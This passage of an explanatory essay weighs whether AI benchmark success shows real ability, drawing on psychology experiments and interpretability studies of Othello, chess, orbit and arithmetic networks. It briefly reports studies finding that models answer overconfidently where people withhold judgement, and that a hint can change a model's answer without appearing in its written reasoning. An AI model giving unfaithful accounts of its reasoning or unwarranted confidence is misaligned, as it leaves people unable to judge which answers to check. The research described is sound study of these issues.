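Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a longer challenge in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence). They accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this definition requires reliability in unfamiliar conditions, which success on a set of benchmarks doesn't establish.

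An experiment from 1964 illustrates the gap between behaviour and ability. Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs that contained people from photographs that didn't. The birds could then sort pictures they had never seen, which ruled out memorisation, but their success didn't show that they could reason flexibly about people or anything else.

In a 2025 study by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people and six language models judged the reliability of news sources. The researchers report that the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. The researchers call this "epistemia", meaning that a plausible answer takes the place of a checked one.

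Gilestro describes the same study differently. By his account, the models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while the human non-experts did no better than chance. He finds it unfair to call the more accurate judgements an illusion of knowledge and the less accurate ones merely a different method. He is right that unfamiliarity doesn't make a method worse. But overconfidence is a fault even in a judge who is usually right, because people need to know which verdicts to double-check. Researchers found the overconfidence by looking at the models' answers, so this part of the case against relying on behaviour is itself based on behavioural evidence.

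Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote in the first half of 2026, and later results have overtaken some of their claims. They played down AI's successes in mathematics as isolated proofs, some for problems that had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That was true of some of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but not of Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis. They also wrote that models struggle with long tasks and, citing studies from 2023, that models can reliably do only a small part of a typical job. Scores on the Remote Labor Index had risen sharply by November 2026, which counts against both claims.

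Their point that AI systems depend on people to set tasks and judge results has held up better. OpenAI's staff chose which Millennium problem to concentrate on, and Alpöge guided Claude for months.

### What psychology changed after behaviourism

Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare AI testing with behaviourism, and Konigsberg builds his whole argument on the comparison. Behaviourism was the dominant school of American psychology from 1913, when John B. Watson published its manifesto, until the late 1950s. Its followers accepted only observable behaviour as scientific evidence and kept beliefs, rules and reasoning out of their explanations. This gave them precise, repeatable experiments but left them unable to explain some ordinary behaviour.

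In 1958 the American psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a wug, followed by a picture of two. The children said "wugs". They couldn't have been repeating the word, because nobody used it, so they had to be applying a rule. Children's mistakes are also evidence of rules, since a child who says "goed" is unlikely to have copied it from an adult. A behaviourist could record all of this but couldn't use the rule to explain it.

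George Sperling's 1960 experiment shows how psychologists learned to investigate such hidden processes. He flashed a grid of letters, typically three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could name only four or five of the 12 letters, which suggested they had taken in no more than that. Sperling suspected that they had seen nearly all of them but forgot the rest while speaking.

To find out, he played a tone after the grid had disappeared, to tell people which row to report. If the tone came at once, they could name nearly all the letters in that row. They hadn't known which row he would choose, so they must have had nearly the whole grid available. As he delayed the tone, their advantage shrank. The results ruled out two other explanations:

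| What people keep after the flash | Effect of the tone |
|---|---|
| Only four or five letters | No help at any delay |
| The whole grid, permanently | Equal help at every delay |
| The whole grid, fading fast | Much help at first, then less and less |

Only the last row matches what Sperling found. He still relied on behaviour, as Shepard and Metzler did when they timed people comparing rotated shapes. But psychologists now proposed an inner process and looked for conditions in which it would lead to different behaviour from rival processes. Konigsberg says behaviour remained necessary but was no longer sufficient, and he wants AI researchers to make the same change.

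Konigsberg writes M(*o*) for the set of all mechanisms that could have produced an output *o*. For a correct answer, that set may include reasoning, memory and a shortcut, and a tester who sees only the answer can't tell which one produced it. He concludes that better benchmarks could not remove this limit, because it applies to any test that compares inputs with outputs.

That is too strong. If a tester collects several results under different conditions, the mechanism has to be one that could have produced all of them:

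`M(o₁) ∩ M(o₂) ∩ M(o₃) ∩ …`

The sign ∩ means "the mechanisms that belong to both sets". Each well-chosen condition removes some candidate mechanisms, just as each delay did in Sperling's experiment. Konigsberg cites a 2023 study that added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In some conditions the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points. One would not expect that from a system that had simply worked out the sums. Those models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the method is sound. Konigsberg rightly counts the result as evidence about process, but the researchers got it by looking at answers.

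Behaviour alone is not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it, because Block's imaginary lookup table could reproduce any finite list of answers. Asking the model to write out its reasoning doesn't solve this, since the written steps are also behaviour. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that a hint in the question could change a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning.

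Konigsberg admits that his parallel is imperfect. Everyone agreed that people had thoughts, and psychologists argued only about whether science could study them. Researchers studying language models want to find out, among other things, whether anything in them should be called reasoning. However, they can record everything that happens inside a network, which Sperling could never have done with a brain.

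In practice, he argues, the mechanism starts to matter when people expect a system to work in conditions it hasn't been tested in. A diagnostic program that compares patients with earlier cases may do as well as one that reasons about symptoms, until a patient has a combination of symptoms that no earlier patient had.

### Moving the goal

Defenders of machine intelligence often complain that critics choose a new standard whenever a machine meets the old one. They call this the AI effect, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". According to the 2024 blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, people said after Deep Blue's victory that chess was just a game with clear rules, and they called IBM's Watson's win over the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a parlour trick.

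The post then goes through a critic's 2021 list of four things that AI couldn't do. One was common sense, such as working out what a man ate if he ordered a steak in a restaurant and left a big tip. By 2024 GPT-4 got most such questions right and could handle simple cases of cause and effect. It still didn't learn permanently from its conversations, and whether it could reason ethically depended on whose ethics one had in mind. The post's author doubted that even a machine that could do all four would change the critic's mind.

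The standard can also matter in practice. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that in October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised the agreement that gives Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence. If OpenAI announces that it has, an independent panel of experts will have to verify the claim, and the panel will need a standard that both companies can accept.

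The psychologists Santoro and Monin looked for a related shift in experiments published in 2023. They first sorted 20 human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as using language and logic, and those that people think are distinctively human, such as having a personality. Of about 800 people, half then read an article about advances in AI and half read one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

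The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. The comparison with trees matters because any article about a non-human thing might make readers think about what is special about people. The project had five studies with 5,111 participants, and some of the studies were designed to rule out other explanations.

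This is good evidence that news about machines affects how people describe human nature. It is weaker evidence for the AI effect that critics of AI are said to show, because the participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone could decide that personality matters more to being human than logic does and still call a logical machine intelligent. The experiment also did not test whether the change was unreasonable. If people had thought language important partly because only humans had it, learning that machines have it too would be a good reason to reconsider.

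### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, who studies the brains and behaviour of insects at Imperial College London, thinks the AI effect is part of an older pattern, which he calls the mimicry trap. Observers start out convinced that some kind of being can't have an ability. When it behaves as if it has that ability, they call the behaviour imitation and stay convinced.

Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in her teens. In 1772 printers refused her work because they did not believe she could have written it. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her about the classics and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro can't think of any poem that would have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that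 he is comparing only the form of the two arguments, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in debates about software.

He offers seven questions for detecting the trap:

1. What evidence would change the sceptic's mind?
2. Does the sceptic say that the system lacks some quality nobody could observe?
3. Does the conclusion follow simply from what kind of thing the system is?
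4. Would the sceptic hold people to the same standard?
5. Did the standard change after a system met it?
6. Does the sceptic object to how the system does something, instead of to what it does?
7. Does the sceptic count having learned from examples against the system?

According to Gilestro, a bad answer to any of the first three questions is enough to reveal the trap. Bad answers to the other four are only warning signs, because an objection to a particular mechanism or to a leaked test can be valid. He then asks sceptics to imagine that AI keeps improving as it has over the past five years, and to say at what point they would give up the claim that it only imitates. Their answer has to describe a test that someone could run and that would also count for a person or an animal, and they have to commit to it before the results come in.

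Gilestro doesn't think all scepticism fails this challenge. He takes seriously the questions of whether a model's words are connected to the things they refer to, whether it has goals of its own, and whether benchmarks reward fluency instead of intelligence. A sceptic who says what would settle one of these questions is free to remain unconvinced. People who say that a system reasons should have to answer too, and Konigsberg asks them which failures or discoveries about its workings would make them withdraw the claim. If there are none, he regards the claim as a definition presented as a finding.

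Some of Gilestro's examples are less clear than he suggests, including the Turing test, which he treats as the standard case of a threshold that people abandoned once machines had passed it. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o on the test, which gave Jones and Bergen a specific reason to conclude that it measures how humanlike a machine seems.

### When it is fair to drop a test

An examiner who drops a test has decided that a pass no longer counts for much. In the terms of the bridge example, she has raised her estimate of how often a machine would pass without the ability. She needs evidence for this beyond the fact that a machine passed. If she concludes that the test is bad because this machine passed and machines lack the ability, she has assumed what the test was supposed to find out. But if she learns separately that the machine lacks the ability, she has found a fault in the test. Deep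 Blue provided such evidence about chess, because it beat the world champion but could do nothing else.

A critic can evade any test by saying that a machine lacks "real" understanding, and that real understanding would make no difference to anything the machine does or to anything researchers could find inside it. Every possible result is then equally likely with and without real understanding, so no evidence can change the critic's mind. Gilestro argues that such a quality serves only to protect the critic's original verdict.

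Probability theory also forbids a milder and more common form of evasion, in which a critic counts a machine's failures but ignores its successes. Gilestro's example is the early language models that found only two r's in "strawberry", which many people took as proof that they understood nothing. Return to the examiner who starts at 20 per cent and thinks that a machine would pass 80 per cent of the time with the ability and 45 per cent without it. Her overall chance of seeing a pass is 52 per cent. A pass would take her to 31 per cent and a failure to 8 per cent, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal her starting point:

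`0.52 × 31% + 0.48 × 8% ≈ 20%`

If a pass would leave her estimate at 20 per cent, a failure must leave it there too, so she can't decide in advance that only one result will count. The two results can still change her estimate by different amounts. On a test that nearly every machine passes, a failure will change it much more than a pass.

The Winograd schemas are the pairs of sentences about trophies and suitcases. Their designers expected any program that passed to know much else besides, but RoBERTa passed and couldn't hold a conversation, which was independent evidence against their premise. They didn't need to claim that RoBERTa lacked some hidden quality, because anyone could test its conversation by trying to talk to it.

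Current language models solve problems like the schemas and, unlike RoBERTa, can also discuss the trophy, suggest a bigger suitcase and explain why a folded coat would fit. A critic may still be right that these models lack common sense, but can't use RoBERTa's limits as evidence. The critic would have to find everyday questions that the models get wrong and people don't, or show that the models reach their right answers in a way that will fail elsewhere.

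## Reading what a network represents

A critic who suspects that a model's way of reaching right answers will fail elsewhere can also look inside the model. This is hard because the network's numbers come from training, and nobody wrote down what they do. Much of the early work used board games, where a researcher always knows the true position and can check whether anything inside the network corresponds to it.

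### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 8 by 8 squares, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A person has to look at the colours of the discs already on the board to tell which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as F4 or C5, and learned to predict the next one. Its training data didn't include the board, the colours, the rules or which squares are neighbours.

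On new games, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen, which memorisation can't explain. The model might still have relied on many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which, so its score doesn't show whether it kept track of the board.

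### Activations and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers, called activations, into new lists. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each produces a list of 512 numbers for every move in the game so far. A person would learn nothing from reading one of these lists.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from these lists. To find out whether Othello-GPT's activations contain the board, they take five steps:

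1. Run the network on many games and store the 512 numbers that one layer produces after each move.
2. Use an ordinary program to work out the real board after each move, and label every square as black, white or empty.
3. Train the probe to predict a square's label from the 512 numbers, without changing the network.
4. Test the probe on games left out of its training.
5. Do the same with an untrained copy of the network.

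The comparison with an untrained copy matters because even a network with random weights passes on some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might work out part of the board from that by itself. Only the probe's improvement over its result on the untrained copy can be due to what the network learned.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which has a list of weights for each label. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the results and picks the label with the highest total. Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, 2, −1 and 3:

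| Label | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, 2, 1 | 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 |
| White | 0, 3, 1 | 0 − 3 + 3 = 0 |
| Empty | 1, 0, −1 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 |

This probe would read the square as black.

Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent for an untrained network. More flexible probes, with an extra layer, misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent on the trained network but about 25 per cent on the untrained one. The low error rate therefore could not have come from the probes alone.

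### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to predict the wrong labels, black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used "mine" and "yours" instead, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. On 1,000 games left out of training, their linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent for a linear probe with the original labels.

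Labelling each disc black or white gives the same information as labelling it "mine" or "yours", if you know whose turn it is. But a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a number that counts towards black on one turn has to count against it on the next. A linear probe can't make this switch because its weights are fixed. Tracking colours had no advantage for the network, since the same rule gives the legal moves for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

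*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated both measurements and compared them with how well someone could guess the board knowing only where discs had been placed, a stricter standard than an untrained network. The linear black-and-white probe was about 75 per cent accurate, which is worse than such guesses, so its result is no evidence that the network tracks colours. The mine-and-yours probe was 99 per cent accurate, closing 92 per cent of the gap between such guesses and a perfect score.

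### Editing the board

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board. It doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose moves, because a layer may contain information that later layers don't use. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

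Suppose a row begins with an empty square, followed by a white disc and a black one. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the researchers change the activations until the probe reads the white disc as black, the row has no white disc left to trap. A network that uses its internal board should then stop predicting that move, unless the move also traps a disc in another direction.

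Li and colleagues did this 1,000 times, changing one disc each time. They took as many of the network's highest-rated moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted every legal move left out and every illegal one included. Measured against the edited board, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, which fell to 0.12 after the edit. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at least 94 per cent of the edited cases therefore had none.

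Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive result, because the network's training games contained no such boards and it couldn't have learned separately which moves to predict there.

Nanda and colleagues made the edit much simpler by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. In the example with three numbers, adding twice the weights for white gives 2, 5 and 5. The totals are then 17 for black, 20 for white and −3 for empty, so the probe reads white. In Othello-GPT, such edits cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The researchers could also remove a disc from the internal board, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

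The edits show that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves at least partly by using an internal board, which its score alone doesn't show. A long list of rules about which move follows which wouldn't respond to the edits in this way. Gilestro counts such internal models of a world as evidence of intelligence alongside behaviour, and argues that they make it harder to dismiss a system's success as mere mimicry. But an Othello board is a very small world, and the network only had to predict legal moves.

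### What later Othello studies found

The main finding has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their features were very similar. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several versions of the rules and repeated the edits. Weights from a probe trained on one version could steer the model's predictions in another nearly as well as weights from a probe trained on that other version, which suggests that the model used much the same internal board for both.

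The method also works outside Othello. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) used linear probes to change a network's internal representation of a Rubik's cube from one state to another, then checked whether the network produced a good move for the new state. Networks whose training had explicitly included the cube's state did so more often, so networks can differ in how much they rely on such a representation.

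Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. This complicates the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates the board and then computes the legal moves from it. One possible reason is that an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the network's internal board still worked late in the game, leaving an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside some shortcuts.

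The network also spreads its representation of the board across several layers. When Li and colleagues edited a single layer, the next layer could restore the original disc, so they had to repeat the edit in several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the layers build the board gradually while also using it. A researcher can therefore read the board from one layer but may have to edit several to change it.

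### Looking ahead in chess

Othello-GPT only had to track the current position, but a good chess player also has to anticipate the moves that will follow. Programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero do this with a search that programmers wrote, but a network might also learn to look ahead by itself.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, the program whose network supplied Queen's playing strength. They studied the network with search switched off, so that it receives one position and immediately gives a probability for every legal move. The network alone is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. We can't tell from this rating whether it calculates what will happen next or has just learned what good moves look like.

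The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500. They dropped those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of the network could solve, since the latter might not need look-ahead. In one of the remaining puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

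Leela's network makes this easy to test because it keeps a separate list of activations for each square. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If this made the correct move much less likely, the original activations must have contained information important to that choice.

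The square of the follow-up move, such as h4, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers typically reduced a 50 per cent probability of the correct first move to 13 per cent. The researchers compared this with the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed. Replacing that square's activations would reduce the probability from 50 per cent to only about 37 per cent.

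The researchers also found how some of this information reaches the first move. Networks of this kind use attention weights, each of which sets how much one square's list takes from another's. Leela has about 1.5 million of them for a position. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single weight between the follow-up square and the first move's square to zero was enough to cut a 50 per cent probability for the first move to 18 per cent or less. A probe could also read from the activations where the follow-up move would land. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

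Together these results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, which nobody could have inferred from its rating. But the researchers chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely and followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

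### Solutions that the network discards

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined these failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied the network's final, move-choosing stage to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move and a later layer replaced it with a worse one. They collected 8,648 such cases, and nearly half were puzzles that end in checkmate.

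The look-ahead was working normally in these cases. The follow-up square was again unusually important, and a probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's chosen move in 97 per cent of the cases.

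Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because most of the discarded solutions involved sacrificing a piece and the late layers tended to favour moves that protected the player's own king. To test this, they changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions it had discarded. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safe play sometimes helps. They tested only one network, and they don't know exactly how it implements the preference.

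The result shows that a network can have a look-ahead mechanism and still not act on it, although the earlier study could naturally be read as implying otherwise. It is also a concrete example of the difference between competence and performance. A tester who marks only the moves would count each of these puzzles as evidence that the network can't solve such positions, even though the solution was present a few layers earlier.

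### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so it must have learned any human chess concepts from the game itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained linear probes for a wide range of these concepts. Some were simple, such as whether the player is in check or could capture the opponent's queen. Others were scores that the chess program Stockfish calculates, such as how safe the king is.

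The researchers repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. Before training, the probes could read little about most of the concepts. Their accuracy typically began to rise sharply after about 32,000 training steps, and many human concepts became readable with high but not perfect accuracy. The network's estimates of who would win first came to reflect the usual values of the pieces, and king safety and piece mobility became important later.

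Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought that the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 mainly because it understood the value of the pieces, and that the next version was better above all at judging the safety of the king. This order matches the one the researchers had found inside the network.

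McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. For example, a probe of the network's early layers could read Stockfish's score for "imbalance", which concerns the combination of pieces each side has. But the concept had almost no influence on the network's estimate of who would win, and it was no longer readable in the last layer that both outputs share.

### Teaching grandmasters what the network learned

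Probes for human concepts can't find an idea that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from AlphaZero's own choices, comparing the line of play its search preferred in each position with worse alternatives. They then looked for a set of weights, like those of a linear probe, that gave positions in the preferred line a higher total than those in the alternatives. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.

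The researchers kept only candidates whose examples could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to find similar moves in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of them. They also dropped candidates that were already familiar, meaning that human games could explain them as well as AlphaZero's games could.

They taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

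| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice a queen later.

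Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had four players and no comparison group, so it can't show that the players learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves than usual, though players at this level do that anyway.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* also reports a test of whether weights found in this way affect AlphaZero's play. When the team strengthened a known strategic theme in the network's activations, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was largest for the themes that the weights identified most accurately. This is causal evidence for familiar concepts, but not for the new ones that the grandmasters studied.

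AlphaZero's victories show its strength, but they would look much the same if that strength came entirely from calculating more than people can. The work on concepts suggests it also has knowledge, some that people share and some that they may be able to learn.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the sun and each planet. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

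They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet instead. According to Newton, this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

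`F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²`

A network that had learned to predict orbits using Newton's law of gravitation should have needed few examples to learn to predict forces, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was `F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))`, which does not include distance. The program did recover Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

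The near-perfect score predicted how well the network would do on new cases of the same task, but not on a closely related task. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules instead of one universal law. The force formulas don't quite prove this, because a network that had never needed to calculate forces might produce nonsensical formulas for them even if its method for predicting orbits was sound.

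*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this more charitable reading and traces the failure partly to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and given each step its own symbol, so before training the network had no information about which positions were close together. The later study supplied that information and made other simple changes, including limiting the network to the most recent positions. The network then learned a Newtonian model, based on forces. When it was given a long record of past positions instead, it learned a Keplerian model, based on the shape of the whole orbit. Both models can predict orbits well, so a tester can't tell from the orbit score alone which one a network has learned.

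Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that tends to represent games by their boards would be consistent, but a transformer trained on Othello scored only 0.70 out of 1, the same as an untrained one. Training on Othello made four other kinds of network more consistent, but it also made all five more likely to give different boards the same label, particularly when those boards allowed the same next moves.

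This result is consistent with the edits to Othello-GPT, which showed that the network uses its board to predict legal moves, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues instead tested what networks rely on when they learn something new from a few examples. The difference matters in practice because the networks that did better on their measure also learned other tasks better, such as telling which colour has more discs on the board.

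## Tracing how a network computes an answer

Probes can show what information a network contains, and interventions can show whether it uses that information, but neither fully explains how the network gets from a question to an answer. Researchers have studied this closely for addition, where answers are easy to check and several methods give the right one. A child may find 6 + 9 by remembering the answer, counting on from 9, or adding 6 to 10 and taking away 1. Each method gives 15, so a teacher who sees only the answer can't tell which one the child used.

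### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a minimal set of connected parts of a network that carries out a particular computation. In a transformer, the parts are mainly attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and layers of neurons, which work on the information at one position. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuit that Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, uses for arithmetic:

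1. Give the model the problem "226 − 68 =", which it completes correctly with 158.
2. Give it a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and store its activations.
3. Run the first problem again, but replace the activations of one part with those stored from the second.
4. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.
5. Repeat this for every part and many pairs of problems, and keep the parts with the largest effects.

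Very few attention heads mattered. They copied the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where the middle and later layers of neurons produced the answer.

The team then checked the circuit on a separate set of problems. They replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages over many problems, so that only the circuit still carried information about the current one. Their measure, faithfulness, compares how strongly the network favours the correct answer in three conditions:

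`faithfulness = (circuit only − everything averaged) / (whole network − everything averaged)`

If the whole network scores 1, the fully averaged network 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.9, faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.88. The arithmetic circuit reached 0.96. That score is good evidence that the team had found the parts that do arithmetic, but it doesn't show what each part does.

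### Adding on a circle

The first detailed explanations came from much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. The researchers used the equivalent of a 113-hour clock and trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. It learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly too, so it must have done more than memorise its examples.

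Inside, they found that the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

`cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b`

`sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b`

The cosine and sine of 300 degrees are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90 degrees are 0 and 1. The rule gives a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, the values for 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

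To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. One circle is not very reliable for this, because neighbouring numbers get almost the same score. With 113 numbers on a circle, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles, on which the numbers are spaced differently, and adding up the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second circle might move 150 degrees for each hour:

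| Candidate for 10 + 3 | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer scores 87 per cent as much as the right one with one circle, and half as much with two. The real network used five circles.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the output. The network's error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five circles' contributions, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five, so the rest had been slightly harmful. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas, and the network answered as accurately as before.

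The researchers could also follow the circuit as it formed. The network first memorised its training examples. Over the next 8,000 or so rounds of training, the circuit gradually took shape, but the network still did poorly on new pairs. Its performance on them improved suddenly only later, as training removed what it had memorised. A tester who tried new pairs shortly before that improvement would have concluded that the network could only memorise, even though most of the mechanism for adding was already there.

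*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric addition in a network that generates images of the answers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network performing modular multiplication turns it into addition, much as a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. The method had seemed much messier in earlier studies, which analysed the network with mathematics suited to addition. A mechanism can therefore look like a collection of special cases because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms.

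### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. They trained two small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours, one standard and one whose attention couldn't vary with the input. Both learned to answer perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles. The standard network added angles, as the network trained on a 113-hour clock had done, a method the researchers call the clock. The other used a method they call the pizza.

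The pizza method takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, so the point lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 9 and 4 each add up to 1. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every other answer has its own line. The network finds the line closest to the midpoint, which is like finding the slice of pizza that a piece of pepperoni is on.

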